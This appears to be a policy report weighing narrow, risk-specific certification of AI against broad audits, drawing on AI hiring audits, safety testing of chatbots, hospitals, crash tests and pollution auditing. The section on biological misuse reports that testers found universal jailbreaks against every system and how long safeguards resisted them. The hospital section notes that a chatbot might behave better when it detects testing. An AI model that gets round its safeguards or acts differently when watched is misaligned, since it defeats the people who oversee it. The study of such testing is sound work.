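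| Native American or Alaska Native | 18 / 41 | 0.85 | 0.12 to 1.78 |

These are extreme cases, since the unknown applicants almost certainly don't all belong to one group. If they did, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure would be 28%. Either way, an auditor who reports a ratio of 0.84 without its range makes the result look more certain than it is.

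### Narrow scope or weak enforcement?

The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the findings, reports that the responsible city department depended on complaints. But 75% of the test calls state auditors made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

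City officials had also reviewed what 32 companies had posted and found one violation, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. According to DLA Piper, the city's reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools.

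Most of what went wrong with this law had little to do with the audit's narrow scope, so it is weak evidence against risk-specific certification. A law requiring employers to audit their tools for "fairness and safety" would have failed in the same way if employers could decide whether it applied to them and three-quarters of complaints got lost. The penalties are also modest, at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which could be less than a discrimination suit would cost.

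Some failures do come from the audit's scope. It leaves out age and disability, both common grounds for discrimination in hiring, and Gerchick and colleagues found that almost every auditor measured only the categories the law required. The median calculation also doesn't match the way many employers use scores. Perfect enforcement would fix neither problem. The audit also has no pass mark, a weakness that a broader audit could share.

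The narrow scope also made outside scrutiny easier. Because the law prescribes a calculation, researchers could compare audits from different companies and show how missing data might change the results. State auditors could also check the same documents as the city and find what it had missed.

This evidence doesn't show whether the law reduced discrimination. To measure that, researchers would need hiring results from before July 2023 and from similar employers outside the city, including those that never published an audit. To separate the effect of the law's scope from the effect of its enforcement, they would also need a place that enforced a broader law just as poorly, or one that enforced a narrow law well.

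### Defenses against biological misuse and other requests

AI developers have concentrated their defenses on a few kinds of misuse, especially biological weapons. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these defenses by having experts try to get around them. The results in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* show what happens when companies work much harder to prevent one harm than others.

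AISI looks for *universal jailbreaks*, methods that defeat a model's safeguards across a range of malicious requests. It found one for every system it tested, so even the best defenses only delayed expert attackers.

Safeguards can delay misuse considerably. In a test of one leading system's defenses against biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past them. In a test of another leading system six months later, it took more than seven hours. Both tests concerned biology, so these numbers show how much two systems can differ on the same harm, not a gap between biology and other subjects, as people sometimes claim.

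AISI tested one model on both biological and non-biological requests, and the biological safeguards took experts much longer to defeat. AISI gives two reasons. Companies build some safeguards, such as an additional model that monitors conversations, to catch only one category of request. A category with few legitimate uses may also be easier to block, because blocking it inconveniences fewer honest customers. The extra work on biological safeguards therefore probably explains part of the gap, but biology may also have been easier to defend.

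General progress in AI did not close the gap. In one public competition, differences in models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. AISI concludes that a system's defenses depend mostly on how much effort the company puts into them. A verifier therefore shouldn't assume that a newer or more capable model is better protected, or that good protection against biological misuse extends to fraud.

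Developers' own results also suggest that targeted work helps. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that filters aimed mainly at chemical, biological and nuclear weapons cut the success rate of 10,000 generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The filters increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points but required about 24% more computing. The 4.4% rate applies to a fixed set of attacks, and people who kept trying did better. In a public challenge soon afterwards, four people got past the defenses on all eight test questions.

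In October 2025, after working with more than 170 clinicians, OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory responses in real conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, the share of responses that met OpenAI's standard rose from 77% to 91%. The update also improved responses to emotional reliance on the chatbot, but OpenAI had worked on that separately, so this improvement is not evidence that a safeguard against one harm automatically helps with another.

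The figures are specific enough to check, but an independent verifier should repeat the tests because OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and reported the results.

All these results measure models' outputs rather than effects on people. AISI warns that a model's compliance with a biological request does not show whether its answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it, and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial showed how much that difference can matter. The companies also chose to build these defenses when there was no IVO certificate to earn. The results support the claim that focused work can reduce a named hazard, but they don't show that a certificate would lead a company to do more of that work.

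### Europe's audits of systemic risk

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, takes a much broader approach. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including the algorithms that recommend content. The act groups these risks into four categories: illegal content; fundamental rights; elections and public security; and a final category that includes public health, the protection of minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

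Each company must then reduce the risks it finds, and pay an independent auditor every year to check whether it has met this and its other duties under the act. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to say what it will do or explain why it won't. It must later publish the audit report and its response. The largest platforms published their first reports in late 2024.

The auditor gives a separate conclusion on each duty and an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under the European Commission's audit rules, one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative, so a good record on advertising can't make up for poor protection of children, as it could in an average. But the overall opinion is then hard to interpret. A platform that left some advertisements out of a public archive could get the same "negative" as one that ignored serious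 risks to teenagers, and a parent would have to read the separate conclusions to tell them apart.

The duty to assess risks is also hard to audit. An auditor can check that a platform considered eating disorders, consulted experts and adopted safeguards. But the act sets no acceptable level for a teenager's exposure to dangerous dieting videos and provides no common way to measure it, so two competent auditors could accept very different amounts of risk.

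This breadth has advantages over New York's law. A platform can't omit minors' mental health just because nobody has agreed on a formula for measuring it. The published assessments and responses also let researchers check the next year whether a company did what it promised. Neither New York's impact ratios nor a count of harmful chatbot replies would show that a company had never considered a risk.

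It is much harder to tell whether the audits have made anyone safer. The same rules apply to every platform above the threshold, so there is no similar group of unaudited platforms for comparison. The Commission can also investigate and fine platforms itself, so a company may improve because it fears the Commission, whatever its auditor says.

The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaching fairly specific duties. The Commission found that X's blue checkmarks misled users, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that it had obstructed researchers' access to data. This fits the expectation that a regulator can more easily prove that an archive lacks required information than that a platform did too little for teenagers' mental health. But one case can't show that specific duties are always easier to enforce, and investigations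 of systemic risks may simply take longer.

### Waymo's crash record and the closed freeway

Broad safety claims can be specific enough to test. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, by Waymo's analysis, its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles through June. The figure covers injury crashes whatever the cause, from a missed pedestrian to a bad left turn. Other researchers could disprove the claim if it were wrong, because they can count injury crashes and compare them against a human baseline.

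Even so, on November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

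Both the crash record and the state's concern can be justified. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo had 180, which is 82% fewer. These invented figures show how the total could hide a problem with closures:

| Injury crashes | Human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| At construction closures | 10 | 30 |
| Everywhere else | 990 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 |

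In this example, Waymo is three times as dangerous as a human driver at closures but much safer overall. A passenger choosing between Waymo and an ordinary taxi would mostly care about the overall risk, while a construction worker standing behind the cones would care about the risk at closures.

The 270 million miles may also be weak evidence about freeway driving. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so freeways probably account for a small part of the distance. A certificate based on the total would need to state how many of the miles were on freeways.

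Even this much driving provides limited evidence about deaths. Roughly 1.2 Americans die in traffic per 100 million miles driven, so average human driving over the same distance would lead to about three deaths. Waymo's routes differ from the national average, but with so few expected deaths, one crash that killed several people could completely change the comparison. The headline figure uses injury crashes because they are common enough for a fairly precise estimate.

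A risk-specific plan for construction closures would have tested the hazard directly. The verifier could stage closures with different arrangements of cones, signs, workers and patrol cars, and require the car to stop or follow directions. By the zero-failure formula, 299 varied closures without a failure would put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. But the plan would help only if someone had thought to include a patrol car slowing traffic ahead of a closure. It also wouldn't test ordinary intersections, so a company could pass with a perfect score even if its cars injured many people there.

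The freeway ban may also lead to injuries if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on open freeways, because some passengers will switch to ordinary taxis. California would need crash rates for freeways alone to tell whether the ban causes more injuries than it prevents. Without those rates, it is defensible to act on a visible hazard before anyone gets hurt, especially if Waymo can regain permission by showing that its cars recognize closures.

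Waymo calculated the 82% figure itself, and the result depends on how it defines a comparable human driver. An independent verifier would need the underlying records to check that definition. Still, few makers of other AI systems could produce a similar figure. A companion chatbot company doesn't usually learn when a user gets hurt, and it has no obvious equivalent of an average human driver to compare against. So for most chatbots, a broad claim based on measured injuries is not yet a practical alternative to testing for named harms.

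### Opinions about IVOs

An expert survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026) asked about IVOs directly. The Center for Responsible AI at Virginia State University prepared it for the legislative commission studying whether Virginia should adopt IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues, one of whom works at the same university, report that respondents considered IVOs useful mainly for high-risk uses of AI, where harm could be "severe or hard to reverse", or where existing oversight was too weak. Respondents rated IVOs combined with other mechanisms "at least as favorably" as IVOs alone for catching real harms.

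These responses are informed opinion about what would work, because no state-licensed IVO was operating for the respondents to observe. Their support for a combination also concerns the mix of institutions, such as IVOs working alongside existing regulators, so it is little evidence on whether a certificate should cover one harm or many. The responses lend some support to limiting compulsory verification to the more dangerous uses of AI.

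The public seems favorable too. A 2025 poll by Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, found that 67% of Americans viewed the idea positively. In a Quinnipiac University poll from September 2026, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development. Such support may help a bill pass, but it doesn't show that certification would work, since drivers would probably also have supported a car inspection scheme that later turned out to prevent few crashes.

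The Virginia General Assembly has asked its commission to study the methods and sources people currently use to judge whether measures for reducing AI's risks work, what other states do, and how much a framework for IVOs would cost. If the commission recommends a framework, it must also consider whether licensing is feasible and which state agency could run it. But the commission can't report results from other states' IVOs until such results exist.

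### What Connecticut plans to measure

The first results will probably come from Connecticut's pilot, which starts in October 2027. Illinois's audits of catastrophic risk begin soon afterwards, but a few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the audits work.

Connecticut's consumer protection department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, in consultation with the Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy, a research body. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, the evaluation must assess the pilot's "performance and impact", including how far it advanced its purpose. The institute chooses the criteria and methods and must report the results to a legislative committee by January 31, 2029.

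The criteria may include whether the pilot met its targets for preventing or reducing harm, whether the verifiers' standards were effective, how many companies took part, and how the pilot affected innovation and economic growth. Because these criteria are optional, an evaluation could report that eight companies joined, liked the process and stayed in the state, without finding out whether their products became less harmful. But the legislature did require an assessment of impact, so the institute would have good grounds for making harm reduction the main question.

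Companies with safer chatbots are more likely to volunteer for verification, so verified chatbots could do better than unverified ones even if verification changed nothing. Testing each chatbot before its company joins, and again a year later, would partly solve this. If more companies applied than the verifiers could handle, a better method would be for the state to choose the first group by lottery and compare it with the companies still waiting.

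The number of conversations will limit what the evaluation can detect. Suppose verification halves the share of self-harm conversations that contain a harmful reply, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Evaluators would need about 47,000 conversations from verified chatbots and as many from unverified ones to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level. Simulating the conversations could make that affordable. Injuries would be too rare to compare. If one harmful reply in 1,000 led to an injury, as in the earlier example, evaluators would expect about 0.05 injuries from the 47,000 conversations with unverified chatbots.

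The institute should also avoid New York's missing-denominator problem by listing the companies whose products Connecticut residents use, including those that never contacted a verifier. It needs this list to calculate what share of the industry took part. It could also test a sample of these products itself, including for a few harms that no verifier had named, such as dangerous dieting advice. That would show whether companies had improved on the named harm at the expense of others.

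Evaluators would need to collect the first measurements before verification begins, because they can't recreate them once companies have updated their products. The pilot continues until March 2031, so the legislature could also order a second evaluation with two more years of data.

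## Evidence from hospitals, workplaces, cars and cybersecurity

Some older certification schemes have run long enough for researchers to count deaths and injuries after certification. In several fields, organizations can get a certificate that covers either one specific harm or general quality. Researchers can therefore compare the two types, although none of the studies below assigned organizations to them at random.

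The effect of certification is hard to measure, mainly because organizations usually choose whether to apply. In an invented example, ordinary factories have 5 injuries a year per 100 workers, and factories seeking a safety certificate start at 4.5. Certification then cuts the applicants' rate by 20%, to 3.6. The certified factories now have an injury rate 28% lower than the uncertified ones, but part of that gap is *selection*, because they were already safer before they applied. Only the 20% cut is an *effect* of certification. A buyer choosing a supplier can rely on the whole gap, but a legislator who wants fewer injuries should count only the effect.

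### General accreditation of hospitals

To treat patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, an American hospital must pass a state agency's inspection or be accredited by a private body. The Joint Commission does most of the accrediting. Its inspectors examine a broad range of operations and focus more on staffing and procedures than on how patients fare.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-inspected ones, using 4.2 million Medicare admissions. Among patients with one of 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% of those treated at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, against 10.6% at state-inspected ones. Slightly fewer patients at accredited hospitals were readmitted within 30 days (22.4% against 23.2%). Results for six kinds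 of surgery were about the same at both types of hospital, and patients rated the state-inspected hospitals a little higher.

A difference of 0.4 percentage points would mean one life saved for every 250 patients, a worthwhile benefit. But Lam and colleagues tested four main outcomes, so they applied the Bonferroni correction, and this result did not meet the stricter threshold for statistical significance. The plausible range is 0.1 to 0.8 points, so the benefit may still be real.

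The state-inspected hospitals were also much smaller. Of these, 93% had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 34% of those the Joint Commission had accredited. The researchers adjusted for size, location and patients' other illnesses, but Medicare's billing records contain little detail about how sick each patient was. More importantly, every hospital in the study had passed some broad inspection. The results suggest that one broad check works about as well as another, but they can't show how hospitals would perform without one.

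A newer comparison supports the same conclusion. Kayfes (2026), in *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, compared 946 large hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by DNV, which also requires hospitals to meet ISO 9001, a general quality management standard. The groups differed significantly on only one of 24 measures, about what chance alone would produce. Kayfes did not adjust for other differences between the hospitals.

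Other reviewers are more favorable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen found a benefit, five found no effect, and none found overall harm. A Korean study, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*, reports that fewer heart attack and stroke patients died after their hospitals gained accreditation. But the study compared the same hospitals before and after accreditation, so the drop in deaths could also reflect improvements in treatment that were happening everywhere.

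Pellegrini (2019), a surgeon replying to Lam and colleagues, counted 170 articles with statistical analyses and found that 79% favored accreditation or certification. This count gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones. Pellegrini also argued, reasonably, that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation aims to improve. This is easier with a narrow certificate, such as one for stroke care, where it is obvious which deaths to count. When an accreditor examines a whole hospital, defenders of accreditation can answer almost any disappointing result by saying that the researchers measured the wrong outcomes.

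Because Joint Commission inspectors arrive unannounced, *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) could avoid the selection problem by comparing patients admitted to the same 1,984 hospitals during an inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. Patients admitted during the inspection were less likely to die, but mortality then returned to its earlier level. So hospitals could provide safer care, and did so while inspectors were present. A verifier faces the same problem with a chatbot that behaves better when it detects that it is being tested.

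### Certifying stroke care

The Joint Commission also certifies hospitals for stroke care alone, and New York State designates its own stroke centers. *Association between stroke center hospitalization for acute ischemic stroke and mortality* (Xian, Holloway and colleagues, 2011) studied 30,947 New York patients with strokes caused by a blocked blood vessel. At designated centers, 10.1% died within 30 days, compared with 12.5% at other hospitals. The adjusted difference was 2.5 percentage points, or one fewer death for every 40 patients.

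Ambulance crews might take the sickest patients to specialized stroke centers, which would make the centers look worse than they are. Xian and colleagues addressed this by using how far each patient lived from a stroke center and from other hospitals. People don't choose where to live based on how severe a future stroke would be, so distance works somewhat like a lottery that sends some patients to stroke centers and others elsewhere.

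Bekelis, Marth and colleagues (2016), in *Primary Stroke Center Hospitalization for Elderly Patients With Stroke*, used travel time in the same way for 865,184 Medicare patients across the country. 87.5% of patients went to a center certified by the Joint Commission when it was at least an hour closer than any other hospital, compared with 38.8% when it was an hour farther away. As a simplified example, suppose the death rates of these two groups differ by 0.9 percentage points (an invented figure). Living nearer changes where only 48.7% of patients go (87.5 − 38.8), so the difference for those patients would be 0.9 / 0.487, or about 1.8 points.

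Bekelis and colleagues also estimated a benefit of 1.8 percentage points, or one life saved for every 56 patients. But an ordinary regression on the same data, which adjusted only for what the records showed, made certified centers look 0.6 points worse. Lam and colleagues' study relied on ordinary regression, so it may be biased in the same way. If accredited hospitals treated sicker patients than the records showed, general accreditation could have a larger benefit than that study found.

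Distance corrects for which patients go to which hospital, but not for which hospitals seek certification. Xian and colleagues therefore compared mortality for two other emergencies at the same hospitals. The adjusted differences were 0.1 percentage points for heart attacks and 0.3 for bleeding in the digestive tract. Neither was significant, so the stroke centers were not simply better hospitals overall.

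This check also helps show whether a narrow certificate draws effort away from other harms. Xian and colleagues found no clear sign that it does, although their results can't rule out one extra death per 100 heart attack patients. Hospitals also treat strokes and heart attacks with partly separate staff, so the two compete for staff less than two safety problems would if the same few engineers at a chatbot company handled both.

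The certified hospitals may already have been better at treating strokes before certification, as Judith Lichtman and colleagues found in 2009 when they looked back at hospitals that later earned the Joint Commission's stroke certificate. Shen, Kim and Hsia (2024), in *Treatments and Patient Outcomes Following Stroke Center Expansion*, came closer to isolating the effect of certification by following 2.85 million Medicare patients and recording when a hospital within a 30-minute drive became certified. Where there had been no certified center nearby, the share of patients going to one rose by 39 percentage points, and deaths within 30 days fell by 0.28 percentage points, compared with communities where nothing changed. Where patients already had a center nearby, another one made no significant difference to deaths.

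The 0.28 points is an average over everyone in the community, including patients who would have gone to a certified center anyway. Dividing it by 39% gives roughly 0.7 points for each additional patient treated at one, well below the estimates based on distance. Shen and colleagues note that hospitals usually build up their stroke services before they receive the certificate, so some of the benefit comes too early for this method to detect. That earlier improvement is an effect of certification only if hospitals made it in order to qualify.

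The headlines of these studies therefore don't reliably show how broad and narrow certificates differ. Lam and colleagues described a gap of 0.4 points as no meaningful association, while Shen and colleagues described 0.28 points as a small but significant improvement. The stroke evidence is stronger, mainly because several research designs produced similar results and the benefit appears only for the named condition.

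The reason stroke centers do better is less clear. In New York, they gave clot-dissolving drugs to an additional 2.2% of patients after adjustment, but their death rate was 2.5 percentage points lower. Even if the drugs had saved all of those additional patients, they couldn't explain the whole difference. The rest may come from better-organized care, or from selection effects that the researchers failed to remove. A certificate based only on how often hospitals gave the drugs could have missed much of what made these hospitals safer.

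Some patients can also do worse even when the average improves. *Outcomes for Black and White Patients After Certification of Nearby Stroke Centers* reports that, compared with similar patients elsewhere, White patients became more likely to receive clot-dissolving drugs after a nearby hospital gained certification, while Black patients became less likely to receive them.

### Quality and safety standards at work

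Companies can get certified to ISO 9001, which concerns how consistently they manage quality, or to a standard aimed at workplace injury and illness. The main workplace safety standard was OHSAS 18001 until ISO 45001 replaced it. Michael Toffel of Harvard Business School helped study both types of certification.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 California companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that didn't. Injury rates at the adopters fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The adopters were also much more likely to stay in business, and those that survived grew faster. Selection may explain part of this, because a healthy company has more money and time for certification than one about to fail.

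*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined OHSAS 18001 certification records from 1995 to 2016 with federal injury data on individual workplaces. It found that workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. After certification, injury and illness cases fell a further 20% relative to matched workplaces, and cases serious enough to restrict someone's work or move them to another job fell 24%.

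The sample included roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI, which sells such certificates. BSI also says the research "conclusively" proves their value, but that claim is too strong. A company that decides to take safety seriously may hire a safety manager, buy better equipment and apply for a certificate in the same year, and the estimated effect of the certificate would then include the effects of the other changes. Employers also report their own injuries, so a change in how carefully they keep records could look like a change in safety.

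*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) found that safety also improved at 211 American manufacturers after certification, with larger gains in more complex operations.

This is some evidence that a standard should name the harm it is meant to reduce, since the injury standard did more to reduce injuries than the quality standard did. But OHSAS 18001 requires procedures and sets no maximum injury rate. It also covers every kind of workplace injury, from a fall to a chemical burn. The evidence therefore supports auditing a company's processes for managing one broad but countable class of harm, a middle course that many verification plans overlook. ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar structure, but it covers AI risks in general, and nobody keeps a national count of them.

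### Crash tests and the side they missed

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, rates new cars in crash tests. In 2012 it added a *small-overlap* test, in which a quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Nearly every model already earned a good rating in an older test that used 40% of the front, yet drivers were still dying when a front corner hit a tree or another car.

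When IIHS introduced its small overlap front crash test, about 10% of the vehicles tested earned a good rating and 40% a poor one. Now virtually all earn a good rating. *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that in real frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* gives a reduction of 11% for cars rated acceptable and 5% for cars rated marginal, though the 5% was not statistically significant. On these figures, most of the benefit came from reaching an acceptable rating.

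The researchers adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. They counted deaths per crash, so better brakes that prevent crashes don't explain the result. But cars with good ratings may also have had other improvements, such as better airbags, that carmakers would have made without the test.

The 12% covers all frontal crashes, because federal records don't identify the small-overlap ones. An earlier IIHS study found that these made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good ratings in the older test. If the whole benefit came from that quarter, the risk of death in those crashes fell by about half. That would be similar to the 46% lower risk of death that IIHS's *About our tests* gives for the older test in head-on crashes between similar vehicles.

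The small-overlap test struck only the driver's side. In 2016, IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) described what happened when engineers ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all with good ratings for the driver:

| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
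| Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

In the RAV4, the structure pushed up to 13 inches farther into the passenger's side than into the driver's. The Forester looked symmetrical under its bumper cover but performed quite differently on its two sides, so an inspector who examined the design without crashing the car would have missed the problem.

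These results show that makers neglected the untested side, but not that they made it worse. IIHS had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly, which was sensible because every car has a driver and the passenger seat is often empty. Makers responded once IIHS planned to rate the passenger side. When those ratings began in 2017, none of the midsize cars tested had a poor or marginal structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). These were different vehicles from the SUVs, however.

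In the older 40% test, both SUVs that IIHS checked on the passenger's side did well. IIHS attributes this to the global market, because countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car. Carmakers had to protect both sides even though no single tester checked both. Chatbot verifiers in different states could provide the same benefit by deliberately using different scenarios for the same harm.

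### Cyber Essentials, ISO 27001 and trust seals

Britain's Cyber Essentials certificate covers five technical controls against common internet attacks: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on users' access, and malware protection. An organization fills in a questionnaire that an assessor reviews, and can pay more for the Plus version, in which the assessor tests its computers. ISO 27001 is a management-system standard for information security in general. The organization assesses its own risks and chooses controls to match, so two certified companies may have quite different defenses.

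The British government says that organizations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer claims on cyber insurance. The controls probably cause some of a gap that large, since they block well-known methods of attack. But companies that install updates promptly are also more likely to apply for the certificate, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the controls. It also doesn't show how well certified companies withstand a skilled attacker who studies one target for months. ISO 27001 has no comparable figure on claims or breaches, so cybersecurity provides weaker evidence about scope than hospitals do.

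Certification can also attract less trustworthy applicants. In the 2000s, websites displayed seals from TRUSTe to reassure visitors. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* argued that TRUSTe did little to verify that sites deserved the seal, which made it most attractive to sites that visitors had reason to distrust. Edelman compared more than 500,000 popular sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that checked sites for spyware and spam. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of TRUSTe's sites as untrustworthy, more than twice the rate among uncertified sites. The difference remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites, which are more likely to seek a seal. Sites with a competing seal, BBBOnline, did not show the same pattern.

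Edelman disclosed in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and tended to err toward calling sites untrustworthy. The first objection is partly fair, because TRUSTe's main seal concerned privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor mostly looked for spyware and spam. But it also shows how misleading the seal was, because visitors saw the word "trust" and few would have guessed that a site with the seal could still send them spam.

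The study is therefore weak evidence against broad certification, but better evidence against certificates that have a broad name but are easy to get. An AI company with a dangerous chatbot may value a "responsible AI" certificate more than a company with a good reputation does, so a certifier has to set requirements that are much harder for a dangerous product to meet than for a safe one.

### Does independence matter more than scope?

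Narrow schemes may look better only because the people who run them are more independent. The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor every year. Each auditor visits three times, measures pollutants and reports to the state regulator.

Under the rules, an auditor could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for false reports. But factories could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors' measurements with repeat measurements by independent teams and found that 29% of the audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it.

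The researchers then ran an experiment with the regulator, covering all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half for a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
- An independent team rechecked 20% of readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

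The reform made auditors 80% less likely to report a false pass. The same auditors continued to report lower readings at factories outside the reform during the same period, so the change came from their incentives and not from hiring more honest people. Factories under the reform also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories cut the most. Factories entered the reform at random, so selection can't explain these results. But the researchers introduced all four parts of the reform together, so they can't say how much each one contributed.

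These audits were already narrow, comparing particular pollutants with numerical limits much as the example plan does for harmful replies, yet more than a quarter were false. A narrow scope doesn't keep a verifier honest when the audited company chooses and pays it.

But independence doesn't explain the pattern in the other fields, as a list of who pays the examiner shows:

| Scheme | Scope | Who pays | Result |
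|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission accreditation | Whole hospital | Hospital | Little difference from state inspection |
| Joint Commission stroke certificate | Stroke care | Hospital | 1.8 points fewer stroke deaths |
| ISO 9001 | Quality in general | Company | Slightly fewer injuries |
| OHSAS 18001 | Workplace injury and illness | Company | 20% fewer cases |
| IIHS small-overlap test | One kind of crash | Insurers | 12% lower risk of death |

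The Joint Commission runs both hospital schemes and charges hospitals for both, but the evidence of benefit is stronger for the narrow one. The evidence is also stronger for the narrower of the two workplace standards, and companies pay their own certifiers for both. In Lam and colleagues' study, state inspectors did no better than accreditors who depended on hospitals' fees.

Independent inspection can still help when its scope is fairly broad. Reinberg (2012) reported that 409 California workplaces that the state's safety agency had randomly chosen to inspect became safer than 409 similar workplaces it didn't inspect. Toffel, who also led this study, said the researchers could not detect any cost to companies from the inspections.

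The Gujarat experiment changed how independent the auditors were but not what they audited, so it can't show whether independence or scope matters more. It does suggest that independence and a narrow scope make each other more useful. The rechecks worked because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same place a few weeks later. If the auditors had certified factories as "environmentally responsible", a second team would have had no specific measurement to repeat and could only have given its own opinion.

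California's law on verifiers bans payment that depends on the result, but this would not have solved Gujarat's problem, because an auditor who reported a bad result could still lose the client's business the next year. A regulator of chatbot verifiers could copy Gujarat's surprise rechecks fairly cheaply. At the earlier price of about $5,500 for 3,000 conversations, repeating the tests behind one certificate in five would add an average of about $1,100 per certificate, plus staff time. The regulator could also look for verifiers whose reported failure rates bunch just below the limit, as the false readings did in Gujarat.

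### What carries over to AI

The findings about behavior probably apply best to AI. Carmakers strengthened the side of the car that IIHS tested, hospitals improved while inspectors were present, and auditors pleased the factories that hired them. This behavior doesn't depend much on the technology, and AI companies and their verifiers will have similar incentives.

The sizes of the benefits carry over much less well, partly because chatbots change quickly. A car keeps the same structure for as long as people drive it, so IIHS could judge its ratings against nine years of crashes. To judge a certification scheme for chatbots, researchers would have to combine results from many versions of many products.

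Injuries from chatbots are also much harder to count. Medicare records its patients' deaths, and police report serious crashes independently of carmakers, but no agency keeps equivalent records for chatbots. Even with 2.85 million patients, Shen and colleagues' estimate for deaths within 30 days only just reached statistical significance. For now, AI researchers will mostly have to measure the hazard itself, harmful replies, as Duflo and colleagues did with pollution.

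Causes are also better known in the older fields. Doctors had recommended clot-dissolving drugs for suitable patients since 1995, years before the Joint Commission began certifying stroke centers, so a certificate could push hospitals toward a treatment that already worked. IIHS chose its barrier after studying the crashes that were still killing drivers. There is no equally well-tested way to keep a lonely teenager safe over months of nightly conversations with a chatbot. A person trying to misuse a model would also look for its weak points, whereas a car hitting a tree involves no such adversary.

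AI harms differ greatly in these respects. A company can count an AI agent's unauthorized refunds and trace their causes, so a certificate against them could plausibly work as well as the stroke certificate. These studies give no indication of how much a certificate would help with a chatbot that slowly replaces a teenager's friends.
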